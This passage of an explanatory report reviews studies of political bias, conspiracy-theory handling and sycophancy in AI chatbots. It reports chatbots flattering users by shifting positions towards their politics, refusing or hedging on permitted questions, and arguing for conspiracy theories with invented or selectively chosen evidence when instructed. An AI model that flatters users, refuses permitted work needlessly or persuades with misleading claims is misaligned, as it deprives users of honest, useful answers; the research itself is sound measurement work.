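Anthropic says that system prompts can appreciably change these scores, so GPT-5 might have scored higher or lower with ChatGPT's usual system prompt. The scores also depend on which model judges the replies. GPT-5 and Claude agreed on 92% of the pairs when both acted as judges, but they differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one reply merely called the issue complex, while Claude did not.

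A model can also score highly without having centrist opinions. It can write equally good essays for both parties and still pick the left-wing option in a survey, as the Claude models did when Aldahoul and colleagues asked them about policy.

Anthropic's even-handedness scores have since risen. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In October 2026 the company reported 99% for three newer models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). This automated news site tested two of them itself, and its judges rated 34 to 36 of the 36 pairs even-handed, but 36 pairs are too few to distinguish a score of 99% from one of 94%. It also found a larger asymmetry in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which declined the Republican version of one email request seven times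 in ten and the Democratic version once in ten.

OpenAI similarly wants ChatGPT to be objective by default and leave the user in control, but it scores answers one at a time. It wrote about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of its own models, scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It penalises answers that dismiss the user's view or that echo and amplify it, as well as the faults already mentioned, such as unjustified refusals.

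The highest bias scores among the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI reports that bias is about 30% lower in the GPT-5 models. The models were less neutral on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show any sign of political bias. The figure is so low partly because most answers have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touch on politics, public policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share were the same, OpenAI's estimate would mean that fewer than one in 575 political answers showed bias. That is still low, but it depends on how much bias counts as a sign, since even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity don't score 0.

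### Pressure from the US government

In July 2025 the Trump administration issued an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It seeks to limit government purchases to language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". A company that sells to both the government and the public might well apply the same standard to every version of its model.

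The order defines neutrality differently from the companies' tests. Brookings points out that the order's broad definition of ideological bias includes concepts such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Anthropic's test measures whether a model treats the two sides equally, regardless of the concepts its answers use.

Fortune (2025) connects Anthropic's November 2025 publication with the administration's campaign. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* treats the training itself as a response to political demands, citing a trait about respecting traditional values. But Anthropic says it began training on such traits in early 2024, well before the order, so political pressure better explains why the company publicised its policy than why it adopted one.

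Brookings found no sign that the mainstream chatbots other than Grok had become more conservative, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer the quiz questions much more often than Claude Sonnet 4 had. If companies are responding to pressure from the federal government, they may find it safer to make their chatbots decline such questions than to change their opinions.

### Training for consistency

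Phan and colleagues argue that a chatbot can sound neutral in every answer and still favour one side. In their example, GPT-5.5 wrote a sweeping critique of Christianity but declined to write the equivalent about Islam, offering a more qualified critique instead. Scoring answers one at a time, as OpenAI does, could miss such differences.

The test uses 1,000 pairs of requests about 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. Both requests in a pair are for the same kind of text, for example an argument that the subject is good or a paragraph on how bad it is. GPT-5.5 judges whether the two answers use similar rhetoric ("sentiment consistency") and how fully each one does what the user asked ("helpfulness consistency").

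The second name is misleading because the score is just the average helpfulness of all the answers. A model that fully helped with every left-wing request and refused every right-wing one would score 50%, the same as a model that gave half-helpful answers to every request.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 14B on about 1,000 prompts drawn from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Half of the prompts asked how good or bad a particular position was, and the model lost points for refusing or hedging. The other half asked for information about a topic. For each of these topics, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one subtly left-wing answer and one subtly right-wing answer, and it judged where Qwen's answer fell between them. The reward for these answers was:

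reward = balance points × helpfulness points

An answer received 4 balance points at the midpoint, 2 for a slight lean and 1 for a strong one. It received 3 helpfulness points if it was useful, 1 if it was evasive and 0 if it was broken. The two scores were multiplied, so a balanced and useful answer earned 12 points, a useful answer with a slight lean 6, and a balanced but evasive answer 4. The helpfulness score discourages the empty hedging that a reward for balance alone would encourage.

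The table shows the results and a separate comparison of Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the political instructions used on claude.ai, Anthropic's website.

| Model | Similar rhetoric | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3 14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 without the claude.ai prompt | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
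| Claude Opus 4.7 with the claude.ai prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |

The trained Qwen model had a higher average than any commercial model in the study, including the best one, Grok 4.1 Fast, at 67.5%. Qwen's score on Anthropic's even-handedness test also rose, from 82% to 98%. Its policy preferences moved from -8.1 to -5.0 on the scale of politicians, which is closer to the center but still on the Democratic side.

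The size of the improvement depends on the judge. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge instead of GPT-5.5, the trained model scored only 45.2% for similar rhetoric. The training also takes its definition of balance from Gemini. Phan and colleagues acknowledge the risk that if Gemini's right-wing examples were milder than its left-wing ones, the midpoint between them would lean left.

### The same model with and without its prompt

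The claude.ai prompt made Claude's rhetoric 11.5 points more similar for the two sides, but made its answers 11.9 points less helpful. Many answers that had done everything the user asked now did only part of it. This suggests that the prompt adds to the hedging Claude learned in training. Phan and colleagues count caveats in a requested argument as a fault, but someone worried about chatbots spreading propaganda might welcome them.

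Consistency training improved Qwen's two scores by about 41 and 44 points, more than three times as much as the prompt changed Claude's. But the comparison is biased towards training, because Qwen started with lower scores and the researchers trained it on criteria very close to those of the test. Anthropic did not write its prompt for this test, and another prompt could have a larger effect, as Grok's did in July 2025.

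Claude also hedges less when users clearly ask for one side. Without the claude.ai prompt, it scored 89.6% on helpfulness when asked to "argue" that something was good or bad, but 38.9% when asked to "tell me how" good or bad it was.

Researchers who test chatbots through an API often leave out the system prompt that ordinary users get. A test of Claude without that prompt would probably underestimate how much the public version hedges. In July 2025, Grok would have seemed fairly neutral if tested without its prompt, while its replies on X were quite different.

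## Why do chatbots usually reject conspiracy theories?

Chatbots probably reject most conspiracy theories because the evidence is against them, so the habit has more to do with accuracy than moderation. A conspiracy theory explains an event as the secret work of powerful people. Whether the US government carried out the 9/11 attacks, for example, is a question of fact, and a chatbot that hedges about it misinforms users. Hedging about rent caps instead leaves the choice to users, because whether to cap rents also depends on what people value.

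Accuracy and moderation can lead to different answers when a conspiracy was real. An accurate chatbot would confirm that Richard Nixon's administration covered up its part in the Watergate break-in and deny that NASA faked the Moon landings. A chatbot that hedged on everything controversial might equivocate about both, and one that dismissed every conspiracy theory would deny both.

Few popular conspiracy theories are true, so a chatbot that dismissed them all without considering the evidence would seldom be wrong. This makes it hard to tell from a chatbot's answers about them whether it is accurate or just dismissive. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a language model with web access check the theories. The model rated 91% of them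 false and 2% true.

### Falsehoods in early base models

Early base models often endorsed conspiracy theories. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. The largest version of GPT-3 blamed the US government when asked who really caused 9/11, and said global warming is a hoax when asked what cold weather shows about it.

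Larger models gave fewer truthful answers than smaller ones. The researchers think this is because a larger base model is better at reproducing what people often write, including their mistakes. On ordinary trivia questions with nearly the same wording, larger models did better.

| Who answered | Truthful answers | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 14.2% |
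| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| A person with internet access | 94% | 87% |

The first column makes the decline look worse than it was. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts, as does repeating the question. The smallest model gave many of these empty answers. As the models grew, false answers mostly replaced the empty ones, while the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose slightly overall.

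The scores are also low partly by design. Just over half of the questions are those left after Lin and colleagues discarded any that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. On the rest, which they did not filter this way, the largest GPT-3 scored slightly higher than the 6.7-billion-parameter version but lower than the two smallest.

The largest model's answers depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt gave examples of a conspiracy theorist answering questions, only 12.5% of the model's answers were truthful. A prompt introducing a professor who avoids common myths and declines to comment unless completely certain raised the figure to 58.1%. Most of that improvement came from the model declining to answer, since only 21.4% of its answers were both truthful and informative.

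The two prompts also produced different answers when GPT-3 was asked which harmful policies the US government had hidden from the public. The "professor" answer was the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, a real conspiracy. The "conspiracy theorist" answer was that the government had hidden the truth about 9/11, the Kennedy assassination and the Moon landing. Like other base models, GPT-3 could continue either kind of text.

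Post-training improved the scores of the next generation of models. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned on human preferences, scored better than the original. Anthropic trained a model to answer as if it had been prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, and its scores improved with size among the largest versions. Without that training, the scores of Anthropic's model got worse with size, as GPT-3's had.

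DeepMind's Gopher, whose developers had filtered its pretraining text more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources, also did better than GPT-3. All these models still scored far below humans. The results are too old to show how today's base models would do, but they suggest that better pretraining text and post-training can each make a model repeat fewer popular falsehoods.

### What chatbots told a curious user

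By late 2024, most chatbots corrected most conspiracy theories. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) put questions about nine theories to ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4 Mini, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Perplexity and Grok-2 Mini. They also tested Grok in its "Fun Mode", which gave jokier answers. They wrote the questions as a casually curious user might, without special instructions or follow-ups. Some questions were neutral, while others, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?", assumed the theory was true.

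| Theory | Typical answers |
|---|---|
| The US government was behind 9/11 or let it happen; Barack Obama was born in Kenya; aircraft trails spread harmful substances; Democrats controlled Hurricane Milton | Factual corrections, often with reliable sources |
| A plot exists to replace white populations; Haitian immigrants in the US were eating pets | Factual corrections and the most open disapproval, but fewer sources |
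| Donald Trump staged the July 2024 attempt on his life; Trump or his advisers rigged the 2024 election | Fewer corrections and sources |
| Someone other than Lee Harvey Oswald was behind the Kennedy assassination | Several theories side by side, with no firm conclusion |

The chatbots were no more agreeable when a question assumed a theory was true. They corrected the theory in 78% of their answers to these questions and in 73% of their answers to neutral ones.

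The chatbots differed a good deal in style. Perplexity most consistently corrected claims and cited reliable sources. Gemini answered 36 questions, mostly political ones, with a stock reply that it couldn't help and a suggestion to try Google Search. *TruthfulQA* would count those replies as truthful, although they contain no information about the theory.

Grok speculated the most, especially in Fun Mode. When asked about Trump rigging the 2024 election, it joked that there was "evidence of smoke" and that the truth remained elusive. Users could also turn on Fun Mode by typing a request for it, so Fun Mode and the regular mode were probably the same model with different instructions. If so, the instructions alone made Grok's answers much less firm about the facts.

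FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that companies build safeguards for selected topics, especially racist theories and national traumas such as 9/11. However, they could see only the chatbots' answers, and the training text could also explain why chatbots treat some theories differently. People have published rebuttals of the 9/11 theories for two decades, whereas the claims about the 2024 election were only weeks old. The Hurricane Milton theory was also recent, but a model could reject it from the general knowledge that nobody can steer a hurricane.

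Training can't teach a chatbot the evidence about an event that happens later. So in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), when researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to discuss the 2024 attempt on Trump's life, they put facts from major news organisations into the system prompt. The prompt also instructed it to persuade users to abandon conspiracy theories about the shooting. When they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to discuss the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, they also let it search the web to verify facts.

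More recent chatbots seem to handle similar falsehoods well. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. The test did not focus on conspiracy theories, though some propaganda takes that form.

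### When presenting both sides misleads

Giving each side equal space can be fair on a question of values, but on a question of fact it suggests that the evidence is evenly divided. In one answer about the Kennedy assassination, ChatGPT 4 Mini mentioned the theory of CIA involvement in its first sentence, before naming Oswald, though it later said that no concrete evidence supported the theory. Grok said it had debunked the 9/11 theory, then recommended websites that promote the theory, with notes about criticism of their claims.

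The Kennedy case is harder to judge than the 9/11 one. FitzGerald and colleagues suggest that the chatbots were noncommittal because genuine questions about the assassination remain open, but they also criticise the chatbots for treating the theories too leniently. Both points can be right, because gaps in the record justify uncertainty about details but are not evidence that the CIA killed Kennedy. A good answer would explain which questions are open and how strong the evidence is for each theory.

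Measures of political neutrality can miss this problem. Bhatia and colleagues' scheme would give the same neutral label to a balanced answer about rent caps and an evasive one about 9/11. Training that rewards balance, like the method of Phan and colleagues, could teach a model to be evasive if the training prompts mixed questions of fact with questions of value.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

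A chatbot that rejects conspiracy theories by default may still promote them when instructed to. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello and colleagues told models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory each participant had chosen. All the participants began unsure, rating their belief between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100.

The table shows the results when the model was instructed to argue for the theory. In every row except the third, the prompt also allowed the model to invent evidence.

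| Model | Tried to argue for the theory | Average change in belief | Supporting claims rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 97% | +13.6 points | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 97% | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | 85% | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
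| GPT-5.2 | 21% | -14.0 | 3.6% |

With or without its ordinary safeguards, GPT-4o nearly always argued for the theory and changed people's beliefs by similar amounts. It was about as persuasive when arguing against a theory, lowering belief by 12.1 points without its safeguards and 12.9 with them. But arguing against a theory produced more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when the model argued for their theory.

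These reductions are close to those in an earlier experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024). According to FitzGerald and colleagues, conversations with GPT-4 Turbo in that experiment reduced belief in a chosen conspiracy theory by around 20%, and the effect lasted more than two months. The 12.1-point fall in the newer study is a relative reduction of 22%. But the earlier participants already believed their theories, while the newer ones were undecided. Together, the two studies suggest that chatbots can correct false beliefs effectively, but they don't suggest that chatbots' persuasiveness depends on being right.

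When instructed to be accurate, GPT-4o was roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and about as effective at debunking them. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed. In many of these, it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and participants' belief fell by 14.4 points on average. The researchers had also removed the permission to invent evidence, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of asking for accuracy.

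Accurate claims can still mislead. When GPT-4o followed both instructions, to argue for the theory and to use only accurate information, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect. It could select suggestive facts and leave out the context that explains them. Claude increased belief more than Grok or Gemini did, even though a much smaller share of its claims were false. Checking each sentence separately would therefore miss some of the deception.

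A second conversation reversed the increase in belief, at least at first. After the chatbot had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had probably misled them, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. With standard GPT-4o, it ended 3.2 points below its starting level. Participants gave these ratings immediately afterwards, so it isn't clear how long the correction lasts. The warning may also have contributed to the drop in belief.

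In the last experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post and said how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against their theory, the proportion who would publicly support it fell by 23.9 percentage points. Arguing for a theory had much less effect on what people would post, even when it changed what they believed. Claude and Grok each raised the proportion by less than nine points, and neither increase was statistically significant.

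### Where the rejection comes from

A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that put the same conspiracy theories to a base model and its chat version. The best evidence from recent models concerns much simpler claims. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of base and chat models as they processed true and false statements on subjects such as which country a city is in. They subtracted the average activity for false statements from the average for true ones. This gave them a "truthfulness direction" that they could use to classify new statements as true or false.

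The direction that separates true statements from false ones in Llama 3.1 8B's base version worked about as well on the chat version as the chat version's own direction. It correctly classified 95.9% of the statements about cities, compared with 94.7% for the chat version's own. Adding it to the chat version's activity could also switch the model's answers between true and false. Much of the model's distinction between true and false statements therefore existed before post-training.

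By contrast, removing the chat version's own "refusal direction" cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base version's direction left them at 95%. However, correcting a false claim differs from refusing a request. Conspiracy theories are also harder to judge than the locations of cities, because the training text contains many confident arguments for them.

*Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales, 2025) hints that post-training affects conspiracy beliefs too. The researchers gave psychological surveys to four chat models, including Gemma 3 27B and a copy of it without safeguards. The copy agreed more with the conspiratorial statements than the original did. On average, the four models agreed most with statements that the truth is hidden from the public (3.8 out of 5) and disagreed with those about UFOs (2.2).

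The first of these scores is not necessarily a mistake, because governments do keep secrets, and people also moderately agree with such statements. Corso and colleagues describe their method as predicting how a person would respond, so the scores may partly reflect the models' predictions about people.

Experiments have shown that changing the prompt can make the same model reject or promote conspiracy theories, and that models can tell simple true statements from false ones before post-training. It is an inference that they can also do this with the evidence about 9/11 or aircraft trails, and that post-training is the main reason chatbots state this evidence by default.

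The contrast between GPT-5.2 and the other recent models supports that inference. All four received the same instruction to promote a theory, but only GPT-5.2 usually argued against it instead. Ignorance can't easily explain why the others complied, since Claude, Gemini and Grok lowered belief by 17 to 25 points when told to argue against a theory. The difference more likely comes from how their developers trained them to respond to such instructions, although Costello and colleagues did not test the base versions.

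## Do positions hold in conversation, and do users move?

Many chatbots shift their political positions towards the user's, especially when the user argues with them over several turns. There is much less evidence that users shift towards the chatbot. A Financial Times analysis concluded that chatbots pull people towards the centre, but its users were simulated and a fixed formula determined how far they moved. An experiment with real people found no detectable effect from ordinary conversation.

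Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the view its user has expressed. Ordinary surveys miss it because their questions don't reveal what the person asking thinks. A chatbot could therefore give moderate survey answers and still agree with committed partisans who state their views.

### When the chatbot knows the user's politics

For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six models. A scripted user revealed an opinion in small talk, asked a question on the same subject and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The scripts were identical except for the user's opinion, which Timoneda assigned at random. A reply that took no position counted as a refusal, even if it set out both sides.

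The models differed most on abortion:

| Model | Behaviour on abortion |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Took positions and moved them towards each user's view |
| Gemma 4 31B | Took no position with almost any user |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and with almost nobody else, without moving towards their view |
| Grok 4.3 | Moved towards conservative users' views but gave liberal users centrist answers |

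Timoneda points out that an average score would hide most of this. A chatbot that gives liberals pro-choice answers and conservatives pro-life ones is like Birch, the invented chatbot that swings between extremes, except that the user's politics determine which extreme it expresses.

Five of the six models gave every user the same firm answer on climate change and Nazism. Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. It also adjusted its answers on gun control for users who had talked only about abortion. Its predecessor, Grok 3, had accommodated liberals as well as conservatives on abortion, so this behaviour can change between versions.

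All six models agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Timoneda concludes that their restraint on politics is a policy, since they can adapt to the user. But this doesn't show that anyone chose the policy, because a model can also pick up neutrality by imitating another chatbot. The conversations ran through APIs or on local copies of the models, so consumer apps, which add their own system prompts, may behave differently.

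Two other studies found more uniform mirroring. La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*, reports that all 21 models in a Brazilian study shifted towards the user's politics. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, and found that their answers moved towards the user's stated ideology, and also moved when the question merely used one side's terminology or assumptions. The difference could be partly because both studies told the models the user's politics outright, whereas Timoneda's users only expressed an opinion on one subject.

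*AI Pandering* (2026) used language models to simulate users with various political outlooks, who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok without ever stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and did so most with the most extreme users. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. It may be harmless for a chatbot to adapt to a user's values on immigration, but it is a factual error to become less sure that vaccines are safe because the user doubts it.

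### Several turns of argument

A chatbot that at first avoids taking sides may take one after a few more messages. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, from abortion and the death penalty to homeopathy and state aid for companies. Another language model played a user who supported a claim, opposed it or was undecided. Each conversation lasted five turns, and a judge model classified the chatbot's last reply.

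In one version of the test, the user kept asking for the chatbot's opinion. In the other, the user never asked for it and simply argued. The researchers counted a topic as sycophantic if the chatbot's final position depended on which side the user was on. The median chatbot was sycophantic on 50% of topics when asked directly and on 79% when the user argued. (The abstract calls this a two- to threefold increase, but these medians imply about 1.6 times.)

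For example, in one of their conversations about decriminalising abortion in Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 began by telling a user who supported it that the public health data backed some of their points. By the fourth turn, without being asked for its opinion, it had said it would "stop playing devil's advocate".

The debate figure probably overstates how often chatbots change position, because the judge in that version looked for signs that the chatbot had conceded the user's arguments. A chatbot can concede a good argument without accepting its conclusion. Still, a chatbot that concedes to a supporter in one conversation and to an opponent in another does not give either user a stable assessment of the issue.

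In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) distinguish a model that changes its position because of a new argument from one that gives in because the user insists. In a small test on contested values, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o often shifted towards the user but scored poorly on giving principled reasons for doing so.

*PoliticsBench* (2026), by contrast, found little average change in models' political scores during role-play. It took eight models through four stages of role-play in 20 scenarios and scored them from -100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). From the first stage to the last, the scores rose by an average of 0.61 points. Grok's score changed the most, falling 8.44 points. Because each model's scores are averaged over scenarios, a model that agreed with liberals and conservatives equally would still look stable.

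### How preference tuning can reward agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains mathematically how training on human preferences can make a model more sycophantic. The paper defines sycophancy narrowly, as agreement with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any kind of agreement.

Suppose that a user reveals a belief and a share *p* of the starting model's answers agree with it. As before, RLHF multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β × reward), with a larger β meaning a weaker anchor, and rescales the total to 1. Let *m*₁ be the average of exp(β × reward) over the agreeing answers, *m*₀ the average over the others, and *Z* the average over all of them. The new share of agreeing answers is *p* × *m*₁ / *Z*, so:

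change in agreement = *p*(1 − *p*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

When β is small, this is approximately:

change in agreement ≈ β × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for not agreeing)

The expression after β is the covariance between agreement and reward among the starting model's answers. It is positive when answers that agree with the user tend to score higher than the rest, and training then makes the model agree more. If answers that correct the user tend to score higher, the same training makes the model less sycophantic.

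Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one in 57.5% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.30. The table shows how often two models would agree with the user after training if all agreeing answers had one reward and all correcting answers had a lower one.

| β | Starting model agrees 30% of the time | Starting model agrees 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1.3% |
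| 5 | 66% | 4% |
| 10 | 90% | 17% |

Shapira and colleagues note that a model already confident of the facts has little sycophancy to amplify. The last column is consistent with this when β is small, but strong enough training can make even a rare kind of flattery fairly common.

Raters who favour neither the left nor the right might still reward support for rent caps when the user supports them and opposition when the user opposes them. Collecting equal numbers of examples from each side would not remove this bias towards agreement. It could also coexist with the slight preference for neutral answers that makes chatbots hedge. A chatbot trained on both preferences might hedge when a user hasn't revealed their views and agree when they have.

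Even when most raters prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons, the reward gap may not appear, because it depends on the average of ln(share preferring agreement / share preferring correction). Suppose that 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 5% prefer it in the tenth. The average is then about -0.11, so correction gets the higher reward, because the strong preference for correction in one comparison outweighs the slight preference for agreement in the other nine.

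Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared mistakes are a bigger problem when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they didn't test this.

The researchers tested whether existing reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had a higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the prompts.

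Next, they had a model trained only with SFT write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less sycophantic on the others. A version also trained with RLHF was more sycophantic overall. This is somewhat surprising, since correction had the higher average reward on most prompts, but a large reward advantage for agreement on a minority of prompts could explain it.

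#### Base models and training text

The comparison between SFT and RLHF is good evidence that preference tuning can add sycophancy, but it involves factual questions and doesn't include a base model. Data on base models' behaviour in political conversations is scarce. Hong and colleagues (2025), cited by Nogueira and colleagues, found that alignment training increased sycophancy over several turns and that larger models were less sycophantic. Some earlier studies cited by Shapira and colleagues found that larger models were more sycophantic.

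The text a model learns from can also affect whom it agrees with. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) tested models in conversations reconstructed from Debate.org and in controlled versions. How readily the models adopted a user's stance depended on the user's political orientation, even when the researchers varied the stance independently of that orientation. Adapting the models with different political material substantially changed which users they followed most. Preference tuning may therefore make models more agreeable overall, while political text influences which users they agree with most.

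One possible remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.30 would cancel the reward gap and keep agreement at its starting level. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of the right size prevents the increase while changing the trained model as little as possible. They haven't tried the penalty in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement. Disagreements between judge models in other studies show that it is hard to tell a neutral reply from a mildly supportive one.

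### The Financial Times analysis

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, March 2026), the data journalist John Burn-Murdoch reports that every chatbot he tested nudged people away from extreme positions, which may seem surprising if chatbots move towards their users. Grok nudged people towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left.

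All the users were simulated. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, each chatbot discussed 61 topics with them several times. The topics came from the Cooperative Election Study, the American voter survey that Aldahoul and colleagues also used. Half of the users had no political background, and the other half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. Burn-Murdoch matched users with chatbots using YouGov data on which chatbots partisans prefer. He says the result held even when the chatbots knew the user's politics.

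James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist writing for UnHerd (2026), objects that the analysis assumed that users would move. By his account, Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's view after the conversation as a weighted average:

new view = 0.8 × user's starting view + 0.2 × chatbot's view

Under this formula, a user's view moves towards the centre of the scale whenever the chatbot's view is less extreme. The new view's distance from the centre is at most 0.8 times the user's original distance plus 0.2 times the chatbot's, and this total is less than the user's original distance if the chatbot's distance is smaller.

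The table applies the formula to five invented chatbots, on a scale from -10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

| Chatbot's view | User at -8 ends at | User at 0 ends at | User at +8 ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always neutral (0) | -6.4 | 0 | +6.4 |
| Always centre-left (-3) | -7.0 | -0.6 | +5.8 |
| -8 or +8 at random | -6.4 on average | 0 on average | +6.4 on average |
| Halfway between the user and the centre | -7.2 | 0 | +7.2 |
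| Same as the user's | -8 | 0 | +8 |

The centre-left chatbot pushes most people slightly to the left and pushes those on the far left to the right, which is the pattern Burn-Murdoch describes for GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. A chatbot that picks extreme positions at random has the same average effect as a neutral one, even though its answers are not moderate.

The fourth row shows why the result could hold up under a check for sycophancy. The chatbot in that row shifts a long way towards every user, but it remains less extreme than committed partisans, so the formula still moves them towards the centre. The Financial Times calculation could therefore show depolarisation even if the mirroring in *AI Pandering* is real. It would stop doing so only if the chatbot were at least as extreme as its user.

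The analysis suggests that the chatbots' replies were, on average, less extreme than the views of hardline partisans, and that Grok's were further right than the others'. But the size of the effect on users comes from the 20% weight, and the model did not allow for users ignoring the chatbot or reacting against it.

Rosen-Birch also disputes the evidence for the weight. He says Burn-Murdoch based it on a study in *Science* of how well chatbots persuade people, but the chatbots in that study were told to persuade. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* reports that training some of them for persuasion made them up to 51% more convincing, and that certain prompts made them 27% more convincing. Results like these can't justify one fixed weight for ordinary conversations. A search turned up no reply from the Financial Times.

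Burn-Murdoch discussed his left-right scale on Bluesky, according to *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a blog post hostile to his argument. The blog post reports that the scale came from data designed to accentuate differences between Democratic and Republican voters, and that its far-left position was essentially Barack Obama's. If so, some of the users whom the chatbots pulled back from the "extreme" left held ordinary Democratic views.

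### Conversations with real people

Aldahoul and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 1,523 Americans to test whether talking to a chatbot changes users' policy views. Each participant considered one policy proposal on each of four subjects: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a three-minute conversation with a chatbot or to no conversation, then asked whether they supported or opposed the proposal.

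For each subject, the researchers picked models that had given especially liberal or conservative answers in their survey tests. They instructed some models, in a system prompt, to argue for their side, and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally. Participants didn't know which model they had or what its instructions were. In a neutral condition, Claude presented both sides.

Across all conversations with liberal and conservative models, participants moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the model's side. The shift came from models instructed to argue, which moved people 10.6 points more than the others. When the models behaved naturally, the estimated shift was -0.2 points, and its confidence interval excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would be meaningful.

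The 3.5-point average is therefore a poor guide to how much everyday chatbots influence people, because it depends on how many conversations used a model instructed to argue. The researchers point out that it is at least as large as the effect of campaign advertising, which in one set of studies moved voting intentions by 2.3 points in lower-level races in 2018 and 1.2 points in 2020. But people's views on a single proposal may be easier to change than their votes, and the experiment measured those views immediately after the conversation.

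One likely reason for the lack of a natural effect is that the models hedged, as chatbots mostly did when the same researchers replayed real users' political questions. As a result, a liberal model and a conservative one may have told participants much the same thing. The conversations were also short, and in 391 cases the participant never typed a message. The main analysis included those cases, which would slightly dilute any effect.

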